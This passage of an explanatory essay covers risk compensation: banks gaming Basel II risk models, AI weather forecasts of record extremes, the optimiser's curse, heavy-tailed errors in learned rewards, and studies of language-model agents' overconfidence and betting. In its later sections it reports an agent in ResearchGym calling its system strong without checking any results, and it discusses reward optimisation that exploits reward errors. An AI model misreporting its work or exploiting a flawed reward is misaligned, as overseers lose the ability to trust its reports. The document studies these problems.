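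The top tranche's risk is very sensitive to forecasting errors. Suppose a tranche loses money only if three loans all default, and each loan is forecast to have a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has a 0.1% chance of losing money. If each loan's true chance of default is 20%, the tranche's chance is 0.8%, so doubling each loan's risk makes the tranche eight times as risky. Wrongly assuming that the defaults are independent can be even worse. If the three loans always default together, perhaps because they depend on the same housing market, the tranche has a 10% chance of losing money, which is 100 times the forecast.

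Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that real securities of this kind enlarged errors in the same way. They argue that most of these securities could have received high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and of how likely loans were to default together. Investors could then hold trillions of dollars of risky assets as if they were safe. Rajan and colleagues note that an index of insurance on the top-rated subprime tranches fell by about 45% in eight months from July 2007.

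The tranches depended on accurate estimates of rare combinations of defaults, so a good forecast of the average loan would not have been enough. Past data contain little evidence about such combinations. Pooling loans can create a claim that is safer than the average loan, because other claims take losses first. The mistake was to create and buy so many of these claims on the assumption that the estimates of small probabilities were accurate.

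### Banks' own models

The Basel rules, which bank supervisors from many countries agree on, originally set capital requirements by sorting assets into a few broad groups. In 2007 a new version, Basel II, let banks use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan, with riskier loans requiring more capital. One would expect risk compensation under this arrangement, because a forecast of lower risk reduces the capital a bank must hold, and the bank makes the forecast itself.

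In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the introduction in Germany of capital rules based on banks' own risk models. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new rules, and these banks accounted for about half of the lending. They moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years they had loans under both the old and new rules. They had to estimate default risk for both groups, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans under the new rules.

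Two banks lending to the same company in the same year should estimate about the same chance of default, but estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the requirements had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

The loans under the new rules weren't safer either. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues report that between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the other loans. This doesn't seem to be because banks moved their worst loans first. Supervisors approved the models with the best data first, which should have made the estimates under the new rules more accurate.

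Banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't. Some of the loans went to companies that used the money well, so the increase wasn't necessarily bad, and Behn and colleagues don't try to weigh its benefits against its costs. But the banks that expanded were the largest, and their failure would do the most harm to others. The new loans were at least as risky as those made under the old rules and had less capital behind them.

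### Overconfidence or gaming?

A bank may understate a risk by mistake, or it may know the risk and prefer to report a lower number. A more accurate model helps only in the first case.

A bank that believes a loan is safe should charge a low interest rate, but German banks charged higher rates on the loans whose risk they underestimated in their reports. This suggests that somebody at the bank knew the real risk was higher. The higher rates could also mean that the banks faced less competition for those borrowers, so Behn and colleagues checked whether the underestimates were worse where they saved more capital. Under the Basel formula, cutting a company's estimated chance of default from 1% to 0.5% reduces the share of the loan that counts towards capital requirements by about 30 percentage points. With a minimum requirement of 8%, that saves €2.4 million of capital on a €100 million loan.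 Cutting the estimate from 3% to 2.5% reduces the share by only 8 points. The underestimates were worst for companies with low estimated risk, as one would expect if banks were trying to save capital. They were also worse at banks that were short of capital.

Banks can game a risk model without falsifying numbers, by lending to companies that look safer in the model than they are. When the rules changed, banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing customers. The problem was mainly with new loans. In 2009, the estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. American mortgage lenders also seem to have chosen loans that looked safer in the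 model than they were.

Overconfidence and gaming can happen in the same market. The rating agencies and the investors who trusted them were probably overconfident, and the lenders who supplied them with loans had little reason to correct them. Even with an honest and accurate model, investors can still take larger risks, as Basak and Shapiro's investor does without making mistakes or hiding anything.

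### Calm markets and later crises

People may respond to signs of low risk even without a formal model. *Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) uses data on stock markets and financial crises in 60 countries, going back up to 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, though the level of volatility itself didn't. Low volatility also led to large increases in credit and borrowing. A 2016 version by Danielsson and colleagues reports a stronger effect where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated.

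Most of those years came before banks had value-at-risk models, so the models can't be the only cause. It seems more likely that lenders and investors have always treated a long calm as a forecast of more calm, and that a model fitted to recent data produces the same forecast in more precise numbers. The study can't rule out that something else, such as an economic boom, causes both the calm and the borrowing. It is easy to search past data for a measure that would have predicted the 2008 crisis, but such a measure probably won't predict the next one (Federal Reserve, 2018). The study's pattern is less likely to be a coincidence because it holds over many crises.

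The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov call a closely related idea the volatility paradox. When outside shocks to the economy become smaller, banks borrow more, and the extra borrowing can make the whole system more unstable when something goes wrong. This could happen through forced sales.

Suppose a group of banks has $100 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets, so its ratio of assets to capital is ten. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the banks have $90 billion of capital and $990 billion of assets, and they must sell $90 billion of assets to get back to a ratio of ten. Suppose instead that, after a long calm, everyone believes a ratio of 20 is safe, so the banks hold $2,000 billion of assets. The same 1% fall cuts their capital to $80 billion, and they must sell $380 billion of assets to get back to 20. If the fall also scares them into returning to a ratio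 of ten, they must sell $1,180 billion, about 60% of their assets. Sales on that scale push prices down again, which causes more losses and more sales.

A bank that looks only at its own position takes prices as given, so it will miss the risk that the banks all sell at once. Its forecast of ordinary price movements can be correct every day until that happens. Better forecasts can leave banks with more risk than before, even if each bank only means to keep its risk constant, because the forecasts leave out the risk created by the banks' response to them.

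### Stronger risk management

Banks with stronger risk management did better in the financial crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if better risk management simply encouraged banks to take larger risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Companies with a high score before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets afterwards.

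In their 2010 draft on the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli found that those with a high score in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed and traded less in derivatives. This suggests that they did better because they had less exposure from the start, rather than better luck with the same exposure.

Cautious banks might be more likely to hire strong risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution, and by controlling for factors such as the chief executive's pay. Their results could still be distorted if a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk management in the same year. Even so, their study is the most direct evidence on tail risk in banking, and it goes against the idea that safety measures always lead to risk compensation.

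The index result doesn't really conflict with the German results, because the index measures the risk managers' standing, not the accuracy of their models. On the trading desk with the $10 million limit, an accurate model permits a position of $429 million when markets are calm, but a risk manager with enough authority can still cap the position at $215 million. The better forecast then makes the desk safer. Stronger risk management may reduce risk mainly because it gives somebody the power to prevent risk compensation.

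### Limits that ignore the model

Regulators can also set a limit that does not depend on risk models. A leverage ratio requires a bank's capital to be at least a fixed percentage of its total assets, however safe those assets seem. The international minimum is 3%, so a bank with $30 million of capital can have at most $1 billion of assets.

Another rule might require capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's model gives its assets an average risk weight of 20%, it can hold $1.875 billion of assets. If a new model cuts the weight to 10%, it can hold $3.75 billion with the same capital. Under the leverage ratio it can still hold only $1 billion, whether the new model is a real improvement, an honest mistake or an attempt to lower the capital requirement. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the evidence, favours simpler rules such as the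 leverage ratio, together with strong capital requirements. It also finds that banks have less room to exploit their models when they are more distant from their supervisors.

The drawback of a leverage ratio alone is that it encourages banks to hold riskier assets, because it requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky business loan. A bank at its limit can't grow, but it can sell the bond and make the loan, which earns more interest. Critics made the same complaint about the original Basel rules, which required the same capital for every asset in a broad group and so rewarded banks for picking the riskiest ones. Basel II's models were an attempt to fix that.

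The 3% minimum doesn't prevent forced sales either. If the bank with $1 billion of assets and $30 million of capital loses 1% of its assets, it has $20 million of capital left and may hold only $667 million of assets. It would have to sell about a third of its assets quickly or find new capital. A bank that stays well above the minimum avoids this, but then the minimum isn't what limits how much it holds.

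Using a risk-based capital rule and a leverage ratio together seems better than using either alone. The risk-based rule makes a bank hold more capital when it buys riskier assets. The leverage ratio limits how much the bank can gain from a low estimate of risk, and it still works when the forecast is wrong. Its drawback is that a bank with very safe assets will find it the stricter of the two rules and will have to give up some harmless business.

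### AI risk models

A bank that replaces its statistical models with more accurate AI models would have the same reasons to expand. The German and American evidence suggests that the effect would depend more on what the bank is allowed to do with a lower risk estimate than on the model's average accuracy.

AI trading systems could make Basak and Shapiro's problem more of a practical concern. In their model, an investor under a value-at-risk limit does best by insuring moderate losses and leaving the worst ones uninsured. A system trained to earn as much as possible within such a limit could find a similar strategy by trial and error, without anyone at the bank intending it. A limit on the expected size of large losses would remove much of the reward for this strategy, although the system would still need a reasonable estimate of rare losses.

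If many banks used the same AI model, they might cut their positions at the same time, like the banks in the example that all had to sell. With different models, a bank that still thought an asset was safe could sometimes buy from one that didn't. More accurate models may produce more similar forecasts because they are closer to the truth, so the risk of banks selling together could rise even if their models came from different suppliers.

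Supervisors would have trouble checking how such models work. Many banks under Basel II already had over 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total. But the comparisons that exposed the German banks didn't require understanding the models. Supervisors could still check whether different banks give the same borrower the same chance of default, whether the interest rate matches that estimate, and how many loans go bad.

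## How can forecasts improve on average while the worst losses grow?

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. On 1% of its actions it causes an outage that costs $1,000, and on 0.01% it destroys data that costs $100,000 to rebuild. Outages and lost data each cost an average of $10 per action (1% × $1,000 and 0.01% × $100,000), for a total of $20.

The agent then gets a better forecast, which makes outages ten times rarer but doesn't reduce data loss. The expected loss per action falls to 0.011. The company likes the result and gives the agent three times as much work.

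| For every 1,000 actions before the change | Old forecast | New forecast, same work | New forecast, triple work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from outages | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected loss from lost data | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total expected loss | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Lost data as a share of the total | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| Expected number of accidents | 10.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Chance of losing data at least once | 10% | 10% | 26% |

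The company now has a third as many accidents as before but loses 65% more money on average. The forecast cut the average loss by 9 and the extra work raised it by 22, offsetting about 244% of the saving. The company may not find out for a while, because the agent has a 74% chance of getting through all 3,000 actions without losing any data.

How much more work could the agent do before the gain disappeared? Let r be the rare accident's share of the original expected loss, and suppose the forecast makes the common accident k times rarer. Each action then causes r + (1 − r)/k of its original loss, so the company breaks even when it multiplies the work by

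m = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.5 and k = 10, m is 1.82, so the company can do 1.82 times as much work without raising its average loss. Even a forecast that prevented every outage would only raise m to 2, because m can't exceed 1/r. The tenfold improvement would allow 5.3 times as much work if lost data made up 10% of the original loss, but only 1.1 times as much if it made up 90%. With r = 0.5, tripling the work without raising the average loss would require the forecast to make data losses 43% rarer as well.

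The company could triple the size of each action instead of the number of actions, for example by letting the agent change three times as many records at once. The average loss would be the same, but the worst single accident would cost $300,000. A company with $200,000 in reserve could survive the old accident but not the new one.

### Why forecasts of rare events improve last

A log of 10,000 actions by this agent would contain about 100 outages and one data loss, and it would have a 37% chance of containing no data losses. A developer would need about a million actions to see 100 data losses.

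Accuracy scores also give developers little reason to fix the problem. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If the chance of an outage is 1%, a model that always puts it at zero scores worse by 0.0001 on average than one that correctly says 1%. If the chance of losing data is 0.01%, the same mistake makes the score worse by only 0.00000001. Correcting the outage forecast therefore improves the score 10,000 times as much as correcting the data-loss forecast, although both kinds of accident cost the company the same amount.

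A model can sometimes forecast an accident that is missing from its data if the accident has the same causes as more common ones. Weather forecasting provides the most evidence on whether AI models can do this.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several leading AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison covers places on land where the temperature or wind in 2020 went beyond anything recorded there in the same month from 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records, with each place and time counted separately.

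On average, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than the physics-based model, and all of them forecast wind better. But the physics-based model forecast record-breaking weather better at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, and expected similar problems in newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes.

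Two studies from October 2026 tested such models and mostly found the opposite. They also argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and developers train them to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 44°C and a 90% chance of 36°C, the average is 36.8°C. If the old record is 40°C, that forecast will miss every new record, even though the average is correct. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome rather than an average, so it doesn't have this problem.

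A fairer test compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this for heat on land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI ensembles. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble did about as well on this measure (9% to 16%), though the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes.

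The results depend on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's own estimates, which come partly from a weather model. Those estimates contain 795,818 heat records for the year and an alternative set contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models' advantage was inconsistent when they were judged against the alternative set. They did better again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Anyone who treats the top of the AI range as the worst case would therefore underestimate the heat about half the time when a station's record is broken.

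The average improvement can also come from occasions when no disaster occurs. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Two days ahead, all four did 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on a score for record heat. For one of them, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain came from occasions when no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. On the most extreme heat records, it did better overall, but its forecasts were 18% worse when such a record occurred. That figure is very uncertain because there were only 28 such occasions. For extreme cold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble when records occurred.

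Fewer false alarms are a real benefit, but they also encourage people to do more. A building firm that used to stop work on ten hot days a year, nine of them needlessly, might now stop on only two. If the firm takes on more outdoor work as a result, and the forecast is no better at predicting the dangerous days, more people will be outside when it misses one.

The broad claim that AI models can't forecast beyond past records now looks wrong, at least for heat. The evidence on wind is mixed, and part of it reverses the original finding. Two of the AI ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study were almost 20% worse than the physics-based ensemble on wind overall, but better on record winds. A model's average score, whether good or bad, seems to be a poor guide to its performance on extremes.

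One remedy is to train and score models on extreme events. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extreme weather to the training data, and they cite an earlier AI model whose cyclone forecasts improved a lot when its training data included strong cyclones. Developers can also score models on events beyond a threshold, as both October studies did. But someone has to choose the threshold and the variable in advance. If a simulation includes heatwaves but not power cuts, a model trained on it may get better at forecasting heat and still miss the power cut that makes a heatwave deadly.

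### The optimiser's curse

Forecasts can be right on average for every option and still be too high on average for the option somebody picks, because the option with the highest estimate is often one that was overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), which reproduces Smith and Winkler's examples, gives a figure of 1.54 for ten options. The same method gives 3.24 for a thousand.

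| Number of equal options | Average overestimate, original errors | Average overestimate, errors halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

If someone's forecasts become twice as accurate and they then search a thousand options instead of ten, they overestimate the value of the option they pick slightly more than before (1.62 instead of 1.54). This is a form of risk compensation that requires no change in attitude to risk. Better forecasts make a wider search worthwhile, and the wider search finds more of the remaining errors. An agent looking for the safest plan instead of the most valuable one will tend to underestimate the risk of the plan it picks.

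The optimizer's curse is weaker when some options are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when three options differ by 1 (the original paper wrongly gave 0.22), and 0.21 when they differ by 2. Halving the forecast errors has the same effect as doubling the differences and then halving the resulting disappointment. So if the options differ by 1, halving the errors cuts the expected disappointment from 0.54 to about 0.11, a fall of about 80%. With a fixed list of clearly different options, then, better forecasts reduce disappointment by a larger proportion than they reduce the errors.

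When all the options are equally good, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm by itself, even if that estimate is too high. The harm comes from then acting on the estimate, for example by staking more on that option, as the gambler with an overstated edge does.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of options and the errors in their estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess for an option with an estimate of 3 is then 1.5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the best guess is 2.4. Done correctly, this removes the curse, but Ben-Haim points out that the probabilities it requires are hard to know. Someone who has never seen a disastrous option may assume that the true values are closer together than they are,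 and the correction can't make up for that mistake.

### Planning further ahead

Many AI agents plan by using a model of their surroundings to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions, then starting on the one with the best predicted result. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and a million six-step plans. If the errors in their estimated values were independent, the average overestimate for the best-looking of a million equally good plans would be about 4.9 standard deviations. Plans share steps, so their errors aren't independent, but searching more plans still gives the agent more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

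For this reason, an agent with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed this in theory and in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. The best planning horizon (how far ahead the agent plans) tended to be longer when the agent had more data for its model.

They also proved an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect model. Let T be how far ahead rewards really matter, H the planning horizon and e a measure of error in the model, which halves when the agent has four times as much data. In units of the largest possible reward per step, the limit can be written as

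(T − H) + 2H²e

The first part is the loss from being short-sighted, and the second is the loss from model errors. The limit is lowest at H = 1/(4e), if we ignore the slight rise in e as H grows. So an agent whose model error halves should plan twice as far ahead.

Suppose T is 100 and e is 0.025. The best planning horizon is 10 steps, and the upper limit on losses is 95, of which model errors account for 5. If e falls to 0.0125 and the agent keeps planning 10 steps ahead, model errors account for only 2.5. But the best horizon is now 20 steps. If the agent adopts it, the limit falls from 95 to 90, while the part due to model errors rises from 5 to 10. Actual losses may behave differently from this upper limit, and the theorem doesn't cover how they split between ordinary failures and disasters.

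Experiments with learned models also suggest that planning too far ahead can worsen performance. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the system's usual six.

Greater accuracy over one step doesn't guarantee better long plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task with distant goals. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst planner. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model makes the best plan stand out more from the rest, so the agent commits to nearly the largest actions available. That would closely resemble risk compensation, but three versions are too few to establish it, and they also differed in how much past information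 they used.

An agent can limit the damage by taking one step, looking at what happened and planning again, as the HaM-World system does. This corrects most small errors before they build up, but it doesn't help if the first step is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

An agent can also plan less far ahead where its model is less reliable. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how large the model's errors are around each situation and shortens the plan accordingly, which made learning more efficient. Other planners subtract a penalty from the value of plans that involve unfamiliar actions. These methods should keep a wide search from exploiting many of the model's errors, but they do little about the server agent's data losses, which happen on 0.01% of ordinary actions. The agent has taken the same kind of action thousands of times, so it has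 no reason to treat it as unfamiliar.

Estimates of uncertainty also help if they are accurate in the conditions the agent encounters. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) tested a model that predicts how wrong a vehicle's position estimates will be. The model was 8.16% better overall than assuming an average error of zero, but 3.0% worse at close range and 1.0% worse at intermediate range. The planner decides how much time the vehicle spends at each range, so a new plan can take it to ranges where the uncertainty estimates are poor. It is therefore safer to rely on such estimates only in tested conditions.

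### Heavy-tailed errors in learned rewards

Developers often train language models with a learned reward, which is in effect a forecast of how much people will like an answer. Training then searches for answers with a high reward. A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has only three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the untrained model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
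|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's normal answers, the reward appears to forecast true quality well, with a correlation of about 0.88. But the worst answer, C, has the highest reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of five raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because C rarely comes up. With a hundred answers, C comes up 87% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47, which is lower than with no selection at all.

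Developers usually limit this by penalising the trained model for moving too far from the original one, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases.

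For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Training could raise the frequency of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds at least 1, with a divergence of only about 0.00001. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the model stays very close to the original and is no more useful. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, adding 1 to the reward this way always takes a divergence of about 1, so the penalty works.

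A model trained this way would behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce something with an extremely high reward. A test of a few hundred answers would probably miss it. Kwa and colleagues don't prove that training would find such a model, and they think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They also tested two small and medium-sized reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed. That is reassuring, but their guarantee of good results also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and they say the errors probably aren't.

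*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that stronger optimisation keeps helping if the true goal has heavier tails than the errors, but becomes useless and may eventually be harmful if the errors have the heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n answers avoids the most severe version of this problem for a broad class of rewards, because the reward can grow only slowly with n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors do no harm or even help training, so a less accurate reward isn't always worse.

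Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap on the reward prevents the catastrophic case. A cap wouldn't have helped with the three answers above, whose rewards are all below 1 already. A bad answer may still earn the highest reward under the cap.

### When many people use the same forecast

Suppose 100 companies each rely on their own forecast, and each forecast has a 1% chance per year of failing and causing a loss of $1 million. If the failures are independent, the companies together lose an average of $1 million a year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million.

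Now they all switch to one better forecast, with a 0.5% chance of failing each year. Their combined average loss halves to $500,000 a year. But when the forecast fails, it fails for all of them, so each year there is a 0.5% chance that they lose $100 million. Each company is safer than before, but an insurer that could pay for ten failures at once used to be almost perfectly safe and now goes bankrupt about once every 200 years. If the companies also double their exposure because the forecast is better, the average loss returns to $1 million a year and the worst year costs $200 million.

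The optimiser's curse makes the growth in the worst losses harder to notice. If the estimates for all the options share the same error, picking the highest adds no bias, so shared errors reduce average disappointment. But when the shared error is a large overestimate, every option falls short at once, for everyone who used the forecast.

Forecasts bought from different suppliers may not be very independent. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models from different developers tended to predict records at the same places and times. They conclude that the models make errors on the same events, perhaps because the models learned from the same historical data. Such agreement is weak evidence of shared errors, because models that correctly predict the same records would also agree.

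Even a correct shared forecast can also do harm if everyone responds to it in the same way, as the forty boats did when they went to the same calm fishing grounds. Neither better training on extremes nor an accurate range of uncertainty prevents this, because the forecast covers only the weather, not how other skippers will respond.

Using several different forecasts reduces the risk of everyone failing together, but it usually means that some people use a worse one. If the 100 companies split evenly between five independent forecasts, each with the old 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 companies fail in the same year is one in ten billion. But they would lose twice as much on average as with the single better forecast, and each year there would be a 5% chance that at least 20 of them fail. A company acting alone has a reason to choose the better forecast, because most of the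 benefit of variety goes to the insurer and the other companies.

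## Do AI agents take larger risks when they predict success?

An agent can respond to a better forecast by taking more risk only if it predicts how its own actions will turn out and acts on those predictions. Researchers have tested language models on both, mostly with coding tasks and football bets. The agents are usually much too confident about their own work, and the amounts they stake are often only weakly related to the probabilities they state. An agent can also foresee harm to someone else and go ahead anyway, and better forecasting won't necessarily change that.

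### Do agents know when they will succeed?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable.

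They then gave ten models 499 longer software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, was the only one that became much less overconfident. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also reports large overconfidence on harder repairs. Three models each attempted 100 tasks, and another copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

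| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If GPT-5.2-Codex bet a dollar at even odds that each of its repairs would succeed, it would lose an average of 30 cents per bet, although its own predictions imply an average gain of 46 cents.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates of the chance that a repair had worked. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount whether or not the repair had worked, so its average estimate was closer to the actual success rate, but it was no better at picking out the failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed repairs, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

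A second opinion from a different model may not help much either. Before any work began, the three models made the same prediction about a repair's success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Agents sometimes lose confidence. Three quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 17%, which was too low. But its confidence had fallen slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on the ones it failed, so an operator who stopped it whenever its confidence fell would have ended some runs that were going to succeed.

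The same problem appears in longer projects. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research problems, one agent reported that its system was in a strong state when it was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. The agent had made its optimistic predictions after changing the code or starting a job, without checking any results.

### Accepting and declining work

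Overconfidence leads to more risk only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the programming task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that predicted its success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The researchers repeated the series 512 times, and each model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

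The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they accepted too many contracts because they overestimated how often they would succeed. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success on every contract will accept them all, because its expected profit is 40 cents per contract.

Experience helped some of the models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts after a few failures, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about nothing. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this difference to risk aversion, since a small drop in confidence can make an agent that dislikes losses refuse many contracts it would otherwise have accepted.

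This is close to risk compensation in reverse, since the model took less risk once it thought success less likely. It suggests that more accurate forecasts would at first make overconfident agents more cautious, while agents that had been declining work they could have done would take more risk. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the forecast, though, because failing might make a model more cautious in ways that its stated probability doesn't capture. Each stake was also fixed at $1, so a confident model could accept more contracts but couldn't bet more on each.

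More capable models seem to act on their beliefs more consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers to some questions to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers.

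For the most capable models, this number explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers. It also predicted their answers when the same decision was worded differently, for example as a rule to act above a 33% chance, as a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet at 2:1. Weaker models were much less predictable. The questions were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, but if the result holds for real actions, a better forecast is more likely to change what a capable agent does, which would increase both the benefit and the risk compensation.

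Other experiments have found that models can take much more risk even when their stated forecasts barely change. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers gave models fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer in advance. The models committed to an answer 48 percentage points more often, while the probability they stated moved only about 3 points further from 50%. A developer who checked only the stated probabilities would have seen little sign of the extra risk-taking.

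*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that models' moves could also contradict their stated beliefs in a version of chess with hidden information. It cites concurrent work that found frequent contradictions of this kind when models bet on prediction markets or make decisions about using tools. It is unclear why these results differ from Smolin and Wilder's. Models may be more consistent when answering a series of structured questions about a case than in the middle of a game or task.

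### How much do agents bet?

A bet shows more about an agent's risk-taking than a choice to accept or decline, because the agent also decides how much to risk. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches of the football tournament and bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. The assistants picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, so they differed mainly in how much they staked and whether they bet against the odds.

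| Assistant | Average bet | Correlation between confidence and stake | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | $61 | 0.85 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $84 | 0.54 | +3.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | $27 | 0.53 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $21 | −0.20 | −18.1% |

Three of the four agents bet more when they were more confident. Claude bet slightly less, because it put its larger bets on underdogs and draws that it thought the market had underpriced.

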